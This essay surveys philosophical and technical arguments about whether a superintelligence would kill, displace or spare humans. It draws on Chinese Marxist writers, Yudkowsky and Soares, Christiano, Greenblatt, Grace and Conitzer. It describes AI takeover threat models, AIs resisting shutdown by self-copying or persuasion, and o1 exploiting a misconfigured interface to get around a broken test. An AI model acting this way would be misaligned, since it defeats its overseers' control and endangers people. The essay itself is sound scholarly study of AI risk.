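In Marx's theory, the unemployed are useful even to capitalists. They hold down wages, because employers can threaten to replace workers with them, and they can be hired when business picks up. Liu Haijun repeats this account and applies it to AI. But it holds only while employers need some workers. If machines did everything, employers would have no wages to hold down and no reason to hire anyone in a boom. Liu also notes that each capitalist wants to pay his own workers little but wants other capitalists to pay theirs well, so that those workers can buy his goods. If nobody earned wages, the owners would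 have to sell to one another. Full automation would make the unemployed less useful to the owners than they were in Marx's day, which strengthens the case for changing who owns the machines.

Liu Haijun also considers whether machines might act against people on their own. He argues that a robot, however intelligent, has no interests of its own and so cannot have a conflict of interest with humans. He asks why it would want to enslave or kill anyone. In his view, selfishness comes from particular social relations, not from intelligence, so any threat from machines comes from the people who control them.

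But conflict can arise without selfishness or private property. A beaver's dam may flood a farmer's field, even though the beaver has no interest in the farmer and no concept of property. A superintelligence could likewise want the land under our cities for a goal that benefits no one, including itself.

Liu Haijun's own article undermines his answer. He warns that when capital uses AI to pursue profit, the chance of losing control becomes almost unlimited, and that AI may then escape human command and bring disaster. If machines do escape their owners' control, who owns them no longer matters much.

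It could matter a good deal beforehand. Companies competing for profit have a reason to skimp on safety, and Liu Haijun is right that each may act against their shared interest. But governments compete too, and public ownership doesn't guarantee care, as the accident at the Soviet state's Chernobyl reactor showed. Yuan accepts that AI would carry some risks under socialism, but he offers little evidence for calling them small and controllable.

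In *Intelligent Enhancement Tools and the construction of New Production Relations*, Yang Qingfeng (2025) sees that the Marxist analysis depends on what AI is. Yang writes that the relations of production remain relations between humans if AI is mainly a tool, but change if AI is an agent. Public ownership is a plausible solution if AI is a tool, but it would require an AI agent to accept being property.

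Liu Fangxi (2025), in *自动社会机械大脑*, argues against the idea that AI could become a non-human power. He regards writing as an earlier "social brain" that stores what many people know, and computers as a new one that can also generate intelligence automatically. He argues that this intelligence is still the social intelligence of humans. This fairly describes where language models get their abilities, but it doesn't rule out AI opposing humans, since some people grow up to fight the society from which they got their language and most of their ideas.

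### Coexistence as a game

Wang and Ma think superintelligence is coming, so they look for a way to live with it. They distinguish two kinds of society. In a single-intelligence society, each new form of intelligence destroys and replaces the one before it, and one side can gain only what the other loses. In a multiple-intelligence society, several forms live side by side and can all gain from cooperating.

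Wang and Ma set several conditions for reaching the second kind. People should stop demanding that AI only obey, and recognize that a self-aware machine can have moral standing. Developers should give machines compassion and as much human wisdom as possible from early on. Wang and Ma also want laws, independent ethics committees and a global organization. They appeal to evolutionary theory and game theory but specify no payoffs, so it is hard to tell whether cooperation would last.

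An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose a superintelligence would get 100 units of value from having the whole Earth to itself. Surviving humans would add 10 units to the total, and removing them would subtract 10.

| Outcome | Superintelligence gets | Humans get | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 55 | 55 | 110 |
| Humans removed | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Small human share | 95 | 15 | 110 |

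Both kinds of sharing produce more in total than conflict, so this is not a zero-sum game. Yet the superintelligence would rather remove humans than share equally, because it would get 90 instead of 55. It prefers to keep them only if they take less than 20, which is the 10 they contribute plus the 10 it would use up in removing them. These numbers illustrate the inequality set out earlier. If humans contributed nothing, they could keep less than 10, and if removing them also used up nothing, they could keep nothing.

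Wang and Ma never say what humans would contribute, beyond suggesting that people transfer their wisdom to machines, which they could do only once. They also list nine kinds of intelligent being that might appear in the new society, including people with enhanced intelligence, robot swarms and a superintelligent planet. Ordinary people are not on the list, presumably because they already exist, and Wang and Ma give them no role. Han suspects that no artificial agent could supply all its own needs alone, which would give it a reason to cooperate, but it could cooperate with other machines rather than with humans.

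Evolution has produced some very stable partnerships, though not always on equal terms. The mitochondria in our cells descend from free-living bacteria that moved into another cell well over a billion years ago. They have lasted because they supply the cell with energy, but they have lost nearly all their genes and can no longer live on their own.

If the superintelligence were compassionate enough to value each unit that humans received at two-thirds of a unit of its own, equal shares would be worth about 92 to it, slightly more than the 90 it would get by removing humans. But a machine with that much compassion is already fairly well aligned, and humans would be safe because of its values rather than anything they contributed.

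Recognizing a machine's moral standing might help even if the machine had no compassion. A machine that did not expect people to switch it off would have less reason to fight them, so *h*, the risk that humans pose to it, would be lower. But it would have to believe their promise not to switch it off, and people have a long record of breaking treaties when it suited them.

### Yang Qingfeng on the break with human experience

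In his article in the Chinese edition of *Social Sciences in China*, Yang describes three breaks in the development of AI. The technological break comes when a tool becomes an agent. The philosophical break comes when the agent becomes a subject of knowledge, able to know the world in its own right. In the ontological break, a new kind of being appears and human existence comes into question.

The philosophical break matters most for whether people remain useful. Today's models learn largely from what humans have written and recorded. Yang expects machines with bodies to learn directly from the physical world, and even from contact with other species, until they have experience no human has had. People would then no longer be the source of the machines' knowledge.

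Yang does not conclude that these people would be useless. He thinks a superintelligence might solve problems that human reason cannot, like the god who arrives at the end of a Greek play to resolve the plot. But he also thinks it might bring about human extinction and a "reset" of civilization, which he likens to restarting a computer. This comparison makes the prospect sound milder than it is, because someone who restarts a computer is still there to use it afterwards.

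To avoid this, Yang proposes an "intelligent contract" between humans and superintelligence. It would be an agreement between people and the machine they face, whereas Zhang Xiaoyu's contract depends on later machines. Yang's reasons are that humans and machines are not essentially harmful to each other, and that each has developed better through contact with the other.

His own discussion of shutdown casts doubt on the first reason. He expects that a superintelligence might respond to a shutdown order by copying itself or talking people out of it, and either response would put it in conflict with anyone who still wanted it off. The second reason is true today but would weaken after the philosophical break. A machine that can learn from the world by itself gains less from contact with people, so it would have less reason to keep the contract just as people came to depend on it.

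Yang also suggests that people who picture machines overtaking humans overlook the possibility that the two will merge. Li and Han expect something similar. Nobody would be left behind if everyone merged, but people who refused the necessary implants or could not afford them would remain as they are, and Han expects the technology to be expensive.

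## Yudkowsky and Soares: humans as matter and energy

Liu Haijun asked why a machine with no interests of its own would want to enslave or kill anyone. The American researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, reply that it could kill people without wanting them dead, just by pursuing a goal that used up the land, energy and materials they depend on. In this argument, people die because they live on things the machine can use and because they might interfere with it, not because of their uselessness alone. In the inequality set out earlier, the argument rests on *c*, the resources that humans tie up, and *h*, the risk they pose, with *b* close to zero.

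### Why almost any goal calls for resources

Yudkowsky wrote the argument's best-known sentence in a 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*: the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of "atoms which it can use for something else". He was describing an AI that could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. He argued that such an AI would be fatal to people unless it specifically took them into account when deciding what to build.

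The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the reasoning behind instrumental convergence in *The Basic AI Drives*, also from 2008. Every computation and physical action takes space, time, matter and energy, so a system with almost any goal can pursue that goal better by getting more of them. His example was a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. He argued that unless its designers took special precautions, the robot would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other people's machines, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

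Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that greater intelligence would not make a machine's goals more humane, because almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He called this the *orthogonality thesis*. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he imagined an AI whose only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, and which turns the solar system into computers, along with the bodies of the people who wanted the answer. Bostrom also thought that an AI might not stop once it had reached its goal. An AI told to make exactly a million paperclips could make them but never be completely certain that it had counted correctly, so it would always have some use for more equipment to check. But the extra certainty would be worth so little that a slight reason to stop would outweigh it.

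In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares combine these ideas with an account of where an AI's goals come from. The full argument goes roughly like this.

1. Developers grow AI systems through training and cannot choose precisely what the systems will want.
2. A superintelligence produced in this way will probably want things that have little to do with human welfare.
3. At least some of these things will go better with more matter and energy.
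4. People live on matter and energy that it could use, and they might build a rival to it.
5. It will be powerful enough to take what it wants.
6. Nothing it wants gives it a strong enough reason to leave people alive.
7. Therefore it will kill them, on purpose or incidentally.

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, classify views of this type as the "extinction doctrine", but their term also covers the view that humans survive and permanently lose power. Someone who accepts every step except the sixth would expect this outcome. Much of the debate among people who already fear a takeover is about the sixth step.

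### Fuel, heat and rivals

*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) describes several ways a completely indifferent AI could kill everyone. It could use living things as fuel or material, destroy the conditions they need while pursuing something else, or kill people to stop them from building another superintelligence.

The atoms in human bodies would themselves be a small gain. All living people together weigh about 400 million tonnes, roughly one part in fifteen trillion of the Earth's mass. Other living things offer more energy. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, though he warns that he hasn't rechecked this. The figure is about right for land. But all the life on Earth, most of it plants, holds something like 2 × 10²² joules, which the Sun gives off in about 50 millionths of a second.

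Soares answers that the AI can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere. If harvesting living things yields more energy than it takes, an indifferent AI gains by doing so. He is right about a completely indifferent AI, but the gain is so small that even a very weak reason to leave living things alone could outweigh it.

Side effects are a more serious danger. Soares expects the biosphere to freeze once the AI surrounds the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures all its light. Earth might not freeze, because a shell inside its orbit would have to radiate the captured energy as waste heat, and a good deal of that infrared could reach Earth. But plants can't live on infrared, so most life would die even if the oceans stayed liquid.

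In a comment on Soares's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano finds it more plausible that rapid industrial growth would wreck the climate long before anyone built a shell. A rough calculation supports him. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If machines on the ground released another 120,000 terawatts from nuclear fusion or from power beamed down from space, the Earth would have to shed twice as much heat. Its absolute temperature would have to rise by about 19 per cent, because a body's radiation rises with the fourth power of that temperature. This would make the Earth some 50 degrees Celsius hotter on average, even without the extra warming from water vapour. The machines could cause this warming without trying to harm anyone. Industry would reach 120,000 terawatts after fewer than thirteen doublings,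 which would take little more than a decade if it doubled every year.

People who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. Soares thinks it would be easier for the first to kill people than to monitor them all, especially as they would try to evade monitoring. Another commenter objected that several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with the person. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilization could make itself almost perfectly safe from humans with less than a trillionth of its resources. These estimates apply to an AI that has already secured its position. A new one that occupied a few data centres would be in much more danger from people, who could bomb the buildings or cut the power. It might kill many of them in the course of taking control.

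### Whether it would need people

In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that happy, healthy, free people are hardly ever the most efficient solution to a problem. They point out that doctors who combine their own knowledge with an AI's often diagnose patients less accurately than the AI does alone. If that is typical, adding a person can make an AI's results worse well before any machine is superintelligent. The words "happy, healthy, free" matter because a machine that did find a use for human brains might still have no use for their happiness or freedom.

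Soares argues that people keep cows partly because nobody can yet take a cow apart and make something more useful from the pieces. Cheap cultured meat could make the cow population fall as the horse population did. On this view, an AI would deal with people only until it could rearrange their matter into better trading partners, or into machines it would not have to pay. People could then lose whatever value they had to it at the start without becoming any less capable. Yudkowsky and Soares give much the same reason for rejecting the hopes that humans would survive as trading partners or as pets.

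### The price of Earth's sunlight

If the AI doesn't need people, it might still ignore them. The solar system is enormous, and Earth receives hardly any of the Sun's light. The exact share is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere whose radius is the Earth's distance from the Sun. With *R* for the Earth's radius and *d* for that distance,

π*R*² ÷ 4π*d*² = (*R* ÷ 2*d*)² ≈ (6,371 km ÷ 299,000,000 km)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

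Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. An AI with a shell around the Sun could leave a hole for Earth and keep more than 99.9999999 per cent of the light.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky replies by comparing the sunlight that reaches Earth to $77 of Bernard Arnault's money. Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, had about $170 billion, and $77 is the same share of that as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output. He could send you $77 without noticing, but he won't, because he has no reason to. If he spent his whole fortune on random things at $77 each, he could pay for only about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point more briefly in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, another page of the supplement.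 Keeping forty-one stones in your house would cost you almost nothing, but you almost certainly don't.

This is a good reply to people who think the size of the solar system is enough to protect us. Yudkowsky notes that an AI that cared about people could keep them alive even in a small solar system. At about 100 watts each, eight billion human bodies need 800 gigawatts, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing their food in fields would take much more sunlight, because crops store only a little of the light that falls on them. Zhao's near-infinite energy would likewise make it easy for a machine to keep people alive, but it wouldn't give the machine a reason to do so.

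The comparison with Arnault is less convincing as a picture of what powerful agents do. The AI would be taking light that Earth already receives, which is closer to Arnault robbing you of $77, or killing you for it. He almost certainly wouldn't do either, partly for fear of the police but also because most people have some reluctance to harm a stranger, even one they would never send money. Yudkowsky would answer that an unaligned AI lacks this reluctance, but that claim needs an argument about AI minds, which the example of a billionaire doesn't provide.

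Yudkowsky also has to explain why a superintelligence would want all the sunlight rather than just a few gigawatts. His simplest reason is that companies earn more from systems that keep trying, so he expects them to go on training for persistence. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, the company would call it a failure and build another. His example of persistence is o1, a 2024 OpenAI model. In a security test, it had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but a fault had prevented the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control interface, and started a new copy of the program with a command that printed the text.

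This episode shows that training on hard problems can produce persistence that the testers did not expect. It doesn't show that an AI would seek unlimited resources, since the task was over once the model had the text. Yudkowsky's argument for that is more theoretical. He argues that training will probably produce goals with many parts, and if even one part has no upper limit, the AI can always do slightly better with more energy. An AI satisfied with "good enough" might also build a successor that wasn't, much as a lazy person might employ energetic servants.

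### The cost of waiting

An AI that already controlled the Sun would give up Earth's share of sunlight by sparing the planet. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the AI will start on Earth, where all its factories, mines and power stations will be at first. Having to keep the air breathable and the oceans cool would slow its building and delay everything it does in space.

Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI by about a month. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. A patient AI with no competitors would lose very little by waiting. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies permanently out of reach, but this happens over billions of years, so the AI would lose roughly one part in several billion of what it could eventually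 collect if delayed by a year, and about a twelfth of that if delayed by a month. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would use well under a billionth of the AI's long-run resources in total, and perhaps a trillionth if the AI only kept people as computer simulations of their brains.

Pausing to protect people would set an AI back much more if it had competitors. Suppose two AIs of equal size each double their industry every month, and one of them pauses for a month to protect people. It ends up half the size of the other, with a third of the total instead of half. If the larger AI then wins a war between them, the smaller one loses everything because it paused. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, and thinks it less likely that a completely indifferent AI would kill people just for their resources.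 Greenblatt adds that even a short delay would also be a large loss to an impatient AI, though such an AI would have less reason to seize power in the first place.

So a superintelligence with no rivals could be safer for humans than several competing ones. Soares doubts there would be long wars over resources, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, one of the main reasons for an AI to kill people becomes weaker.

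### Slight kindness

Since sparing humanity would cost so little, Christiano argues that even a tiny preference about people would matter more than the resources. The condition is simple. Let *V* be the value to the AI of using everything it can reach for its other goals, *s* the share it loses by sparing humans, and *k* the value it places on their survival. It spares them if

*k* > *s* × *V*.

With *s* at a billionth, *k* only has to be a billionth of *V*. But a billionth of the reachable universe contains several galaxies, so a concern just strong enough for the AI to give up one star is too weak. A much weaker concern would be enough if the AI's other goals have diminishing returns, because the last few galaxies then add little to *V*.

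The condition can be demanding. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that counts each killing as a loss of 1 unit and can get 1,000 units from a star, and suggests that it would slow its growth to avoid killing anyone. This AI would value eight billion lives as much as eight million stars. But if a month's delay meant losing one part in a hundred billion of some 10²¹ reachable stars, the AI would lose ten billion stars by waiting, so it would not wait. It would spare people only if it valued each life more than a thousand times as highly as the commenter supposes.

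Christiano's evidence that AIs might care enough comes mostly from human behaviour. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment and on honouring gods that most of them don't believe in. He estimates that we would collectively give more than a millionth of our resources to the wishes of whatever weak creatures we met. Humans are our only example of a highly intelligent species, and nobody designed them to be kind. AI systems learn from human writing, and their training often rewards them for treating people well, so he sees no reason to be confident that they will be a million times less kind than we are. He also warns that an AI's slight dislike of humans could be just as decisive as a slight liking.

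Soares replies that an AI could care slightly about something like humans without keeping actual humans alive. People who love nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals from the inside if they could. A superintelligence that was fond of people might similarly edit them, or replace them with something it liked better. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from the supplement, he and Yudkowsky list other ways slight caring could go wrong. An AI might grant every human wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might preserve the moral outlook of the 2020s forever, or decide that all animals count nearly equally and build a paradise for nematode worms. They conclude that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target.

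Dogs are an example of what Soares means. People have liked these descendants of wolves for thousands of years, and have bred some of them into pugs that struggle to breathe. But wolves still exist, because some people want them left as they are.

Christiano answered that helping creatures without ruining them is not so difficult. If humans tried to help a weaker species that could talk, and it objected strongly to the plan, most people would try something else. An AI wouldn't need a perfect theory of what humans really want to notice that they don't want to die. This seems right about killing but less so about subtler changes, because people might agree to each of a hundred small alterations and end up as something they would have hated at the start. Soares said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards thinking that an unaligned AI would keep existing humans and warp them, though he did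 not say this was likely.

The examples of bad wishes and nematode paradises give good reasons to think that a slightly kind superintelligence could give people a terrible future. But people are still alive in many of those futures, so the examples don't show that everyone would die, as the book's title claims. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI would be even slightly kind, or that its kindness would survive once it began to examine and rewrite its own goals. Christiano thinks they have never adequately explained these doubts.

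### Paying the AI from somewhere else

Humans could try to bargain with the AI before it became powerful, by releasing it or cooperating with it in return for a promise to spare them. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Yudkowsky and Soares object that nobody could punish the AI for breaking its word once it was superintelligent. A sense of honour might make it keep the promise anyway, but they see no reason to expect it to have one. People could check its intentions beforehand only if they understood its mind very well, and Soares thinks that anyone who understood it that well could probably build an aligned AI instead.

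Some researchers look for a buyer with more to offer, such as aliens or the descendants of humans in a world where alignment succeeded. The parties might never communicate, and each would act on its prediction of what the other would do, which is known as *acausal trade*. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi works out a version that uses simulations. He traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson and to what Bostrom called "anthropic capture".

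1. In some possible futures, humans build an aligned superintelligence and gain control of a large part of the universe.
2. They simulate many societies like ours, each about to build a superintelligence, in enough detail to fool a young AI.
3. If a simulated AI takes over but binds itself never to harm humans, they give it ten real planets. If not, it gets at most a computer to run on.
4. An AI that takes over our world can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations.
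5. It therefore spares Earth, giving up one planet if its world is real for the chance of ten if it isn't.

If the AI puts the probability that it is in such a simulation at *p* and values every planet equally, sparing Earth gains it an expected 10*p* planets and loses it an expected 1 − *p*. It therefore comes out ahead if *p* is greater than 1/11, or about 9 per cent. It has to commit to this before it becomes clever enough to find out which world it is in. Like Zhang Xiaoyu's contract, the scheme makes humans useful as a test of how a machine treats the weak, but the judge is a possible simulator instead of a successor.

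An AI could run simulations too. One commenter suggested that a victorious AI might create many worlds in which ruthless young AIs get what they want, so that its younger self would have no reason to be merciful. Others pointed out that nobody can bind their descendants to keep the bargain. A million years later, the survivors might decide they had better uses for ten planets. Matolcsi says he would feel obliged to keep his word, and that a small minority could supply the resources for the whole scheme.

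Soares thinks the simulations are a distraction, because an AI that cares about the real world will care only about how much the survivors can offer. He doubts that they could offer enough. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, chance events split history into branches, and survivors in one branch would be buying the lives of people in another. If alignment is too hard for us, humanity might survive in hardly any branches that resemble ours, even if we give it a 20 per cent chance because we don't know how hard alignment is. If survival took 75 lucky coin tosses, about 4 × 10²² branches would fail for every one that survived. Even if the survivors gave up everything they owned, they could barely buy one star for everyone else.

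Matolcsi replied that history is not so rigid, since chance affects who falls ill, who loses an election and even who is born. Soares agreed that history could change a good deal over fifty years, but was less sure about the last few years before a takeover. He considers it plausible that an AI would scan people's brains and later sell the scans to aliens who felt sorry for us. He counts that as dying, as most people probably would.

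Even supporters of these bargains don't recommend relying on them. The bargains depend on how many kind civilizations exist, how an alien mind reasons about simulations, and whether anyone wants to give up resources for them. We have almost no evidence about any of these.

### Greenblatt's estimates

In an early comment on Soares's post, Greenblatt gave a 50 per cent chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and he later lowered this to about 20 per cent. In the 2025 notes, which he describes as low-effort and very speculative, he estimates that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25 per cent chance of human extinction. He counts people as dead if the AI drastically changes their personalities or copies their brains into a computer against their will, so his figures include much of the warping that Soares fears.

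He attributes about 15 percentage points of the extinction risk to industrial expansion, 5 to the takeover itself, and 4 to AIs that actively want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition. The takeover is more likely to kill any given person than to wipe out humanity. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects fighting, failed takeover attempts and efforts to secure power to kill about a quarter of people on average. A very slight concern for humans would do little to prevent these deaths, because sparing people could keep the AI from winning. A weaker AI might well kill more people than a stronger one, because it would have fewer ways to win without violence.

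In Greenblatt's estimate, the risk that an AI's industrial expansion kills people depends almost entirely on whether the AI is slightly kind or is offered a bargain to spare them. He thinks it about 85 per cent likely that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either from its own preferences or because someone else would give it something in return. He puts the chance that this motive would be insufficient at 15 to 20 per cent, which leaves roughly a 70 per cent chance that people have enough protection. After also allowing for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity.

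The reader who proposed the star example accepted the general reasoning but put the chance of even a small motive at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Replacing Greenblatt's 85 per cent with that figure, and keeping everything else much the same, raises the chance that expansion kills most people from about 25 per cent to nearly 90 per cent.

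## Katja Grace and others on the comparison with ants

Greenblatt's estimates depend partly on whether anyone would give an AI something in return for sparing people. People might do that themselves, by working for the AI or trading with it. A common reply is that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace, who led the survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Thompson cites, examines this reply in *We don't trade with ants* (2023). She asks why we don't, and concludes that the usual explanation is mostly wrong.

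### Jobs for ants

The explanation she rejects goes roughly like this.

1. Humans are far bigger, stronger and cleverer than ants.
2. Anything ants can do, humans can do better.
3. If ants had something we wanted, we could take it.
4. We therefore have no reason to trade with them.
5. An advanced AI would stand to us as we stand to ants, so it would have no reason to trade with us.

Grace denies the second and third steps. Ants fit into places that people can't reach. They could clear the buildup from pipes, clean the outsides of tall buildings, carry glue to a crack, check for smoke inside a wall, or dig a tunnel for a new pipe without anyone having to dig up the garden. They could also guard crops, spy, and track the scent of explosives or disease. Some species already do complicated work for themselves. Leafcutter ants, for example, farm a fungus and stop collecting any kind of leaf that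 poisons it.

Most of what ants could offer us is labour, which we can't seize by force. We could seize at most their dirt and a few crumbs. Trade can create value whenever one party can do something the other needs, but Grace thinks people often mistakenly picture it as a swap of objects with fixed values.

She also estimates what the ants would have to be paid. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms of food, which would cost about $3 as sugar. She raises this to $5 because the ants would have to do better than they could by foraging. To estimate their output, she uses meat ants, which take weeks to strip a carcass. A colony that needed three weeks for a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, a small marsupial, would be moving about 70 grams a day. That is more than the roughly 50 grams of crumbs she would expect on the floor of a small cafeteria. The ants would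 eat far more sugar than they cleared in crumbs, but they would still be a bargain, because $5 pays for less than nine minutes of human cleaning at the $35 an hour she found for light work. She thinks the ants would have a bigger advantage inside pipes than on floors.

According to Grace, we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would pay for it. She adds that they may lack the necessary concepts, and the memory and stable identity to keep a promise they made five minutes ago. Even a very simple message would benefit both sides, such as telling the ants in a kitchen that they would get a plate of honey in the garden if they left now.

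The main obstacle to trading with ants is that we can't talk to them. AI systems can already talk to people, so they wouldn't face that obstacle in trading with us. A superintelligence might have many concepts that we couldn't follow, but Grace points out that an offer like "go over there and we won't kill you" doesn't require them.

She concedes that humans could be worse placed than ants in another respect, because ants can do many things that people can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything that people can. She wonders whether an AI would want to trade with ants for longer than with humans, since it could probably work out how to talk to the ants. But an AI might become very powerful before it could match people at everything, and she expects that people would then still be useful for some niche tasks for a while. Today's systems are similarly uneven. They can produce new mathematics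 but can't finish many ordinary freelance projects.

One could answer that being impossible to talk to is just another way of being useless, so our treatment of ants still shows how the powerful treat the useless. Grace partly accepts this, but she thinks the inability to communicate makes ants more useless than a creature that merely lacks skills. An unskilled person can understand a request to move, so the other side can get them out of the way without killing them.

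### Whether talking is enough

Several readers of the essay objected that ants lack much more than a language. An ant's body may be able to clean a pipe, but a colony can't understand that somebody wants the pipe clean or reorganize its work to do it. Ants help people only when the task is very close to what ants already do. Grace mentions that farmers have used ants against pests since about AD 400. Citrus growers in southern China hung weaver ant nests in their trees and joined the trees with bamboo strips so the ants could cross. The growers didn't need to communicate with the ants, which ate the insects on the fruit because that is how they feed.

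If ants fail as trading partners because they can't think flexibly enough, humans might fail for the same reason compared with a superintelligence. A defender of Grace can reply that making deals takes a certain level of ability, which humans have and ants don't. That level seems fairly low, since macaques at a temple in Bali snatch tourists' glasses and phones, then give them back for food. People can also make promises, remember them and notice when the other side breaks its own. They could still do this however clever the other side became.

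It is less clear that humanity as a whole could keep a promise. Suppose an AI offered to leave people alone if they stayed out of certain regions. Ants ignore our property lines because they don't know about them, but some people would ignore the AI's on principle, because it had claimed land where others already lived, and a few would try to sabotage it. One reader guessed that between 0.1 per cent (eight million people) and 20 per cent would do so, depending on the population.

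An AI would also offer people only a limited amount to move out of the way. In the inequality set out earlier, it gains *c* + *h* − *b* if people are gone, and it can remove them itself by spending *r*. It would therefore offer them no more than the smaller of *r* and *c* + *h* − *b* to leave. The more easily it could remove them, the less it would offer. People would also need somewhere to go. Ants in a kitchen can move to the garden, but people would have nowhere to move if the AI wanted all the space they could live in.

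For the other jobs on Grace's list, ants would have to compete with tools. Plumbers use cameras to see inside pipes, so if ants could talk, a plumber would hire them only if they were cheaper or better than a camera. They might well be, because people still can't build a machine as small and cheap as an ant. But a superintelligence could keep improving its tools. It would never pay more for human work than the best substitute cost, and that cost would fall. Economists would add that comparative advantage can keep a worse worker in a job, at least if the wage covers the worker's upkeep.

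Even people worth hiring could be robbed or enslaved. We can't force ants to work, partly because they don't understand threats, but humans do understand them. An AI that can threaten to kill people unless they move can also threaten to kill them unless they work. The slaves on Caribbean sugar plantations did valuable work and could talk to their owners, but this didn't protect them. An AI might similarly treat its workers more like livestock than ants, giving them just enough food and entertainment to keep them going. Thompson's model, which compares robbery with taxation, is relevant to how much such an AI would leave them.

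These objections have less force while an AI is still weak. It would have to trade for what it couldn't take, and it might care about its reputation with the people it dealt with. Grace's argument is therefore strongest as a claim about the early years of powerful AI.

### Humans who serve ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer assumes that a superintelligence would want to help us and asks whether we could tell it how. He worries that it would have options no human has ever imagined. Nobody can give an example of such an option, so he instead supposes that ants have somehow made humans serve them. The humans must do what the ants would want in the ants' own terms, not what humans think would be good for ants. Conitzer describes the results in seven short, invented memoirs.

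In the simplest case, the humans build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters. They never develop science, because the ants can't recognize any use for it, so when a disease starts killing the ants, the humans don't know what to do. In another memoir, the humans get deep satisfaction from every anteater they kill. They cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the animals next to the colonies so they can spear them, sometimes too late to protect the ants. The ants would have been better off without humans, but they couldn't have foreseen this because they can't understand what an anteater farm is. Conitzer thinks the standard paperclip maximizer story is misleading in this respect, because its readers can see what the machine will do and why.

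Stricter rules prevent the farms but create other problems. If the humans may study whatever they like but act only as before, they identify the fungus killing the colonies and do nothing about it. If they may only give the ants information, they can say where to find food but can't explain infection. If they may act only in ways that ants can recognize, they lead infected ants away from the nest but can't develop an antifungal drug. In all three stories, the colonies collapse. Some AI researchers propose similar restrictions for safety, such as building systems that only answer questions.

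The last two memoirs give the humans more freedom. In one, they may do anything except alter the ant hill, which is sacred. They fill other planets with laboratories devoted to the ants' safety and plan to steer the Earth away from the ageing Sun. The ants stay as they are and never learn what a planet is. In the other, the humans must do what the ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides, after some controversy, to put ants on spaceships travelling near the speed of light so the ants can watch other colonies develop at high speed. Conitzer doubts that there is a fact about what ants would want here, because they would have to become very different from ants to have a view on space travel.

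The stories about the fungus are less alarming for humans than they look, because people, unlike ants, can ask for good health in general. Patients who know nothing about pharmacology can ask for a cure, find out about the side effects and refuse the treatment. Words like "health" and "consent" apply even to drugs that nobody has invented yet.

Conitzer's problem returns in cases that our general words don't resolve. If a machine copies someone's brain into a computer and destroys the original, Soares would say that the person has died, while others would say that the person has survived. An instruction to keep people alive doesn't settle who is right, and a superintelligence would probably face many harder cases, including some that we couldn't understand even with help. An obedient machine wouldn't discard humans, but they would be of limited use even in deciding what it should do for them.

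Grace and Conitzer can both be right, because agreeing to leave a house takes few shared concepts, while planning a species' whole future takes many. But if Conitzer is right, trade is riskier, because a party that doesn't understand its situation can't tell a good offer from a bad one. For example, ants that accept honey in exchange for leaving a house might move into a garden that the owner is about to flood.

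Conitzer suspects that many alignment researchers imagine a smaller gap between humans and machines. A machine might be dangerous because it was much faster than people or better at engineering, even if it understood some things less well. Or it might understand every subject about as well as a gifted person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could then still contribute usefully to decisions. Given how recently humans appeared, he doubts that intelligence stops so close to our level, and he suggests that quantum physics is already near the limit of what we can grasp.

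Conitzer thinks that if the gap between a superintelligence and us really is as wide as the one between us and ants, alignment will require answers to some of the hardest questions in philosophy, including whether there are moral facts. If there are, a superintelligence could perhaps discover and act on them without detailed instructions. But that might not save us, and Conitzer asks whether we would accept the result if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with lizards.

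### Zeng Yi on respect for the weak

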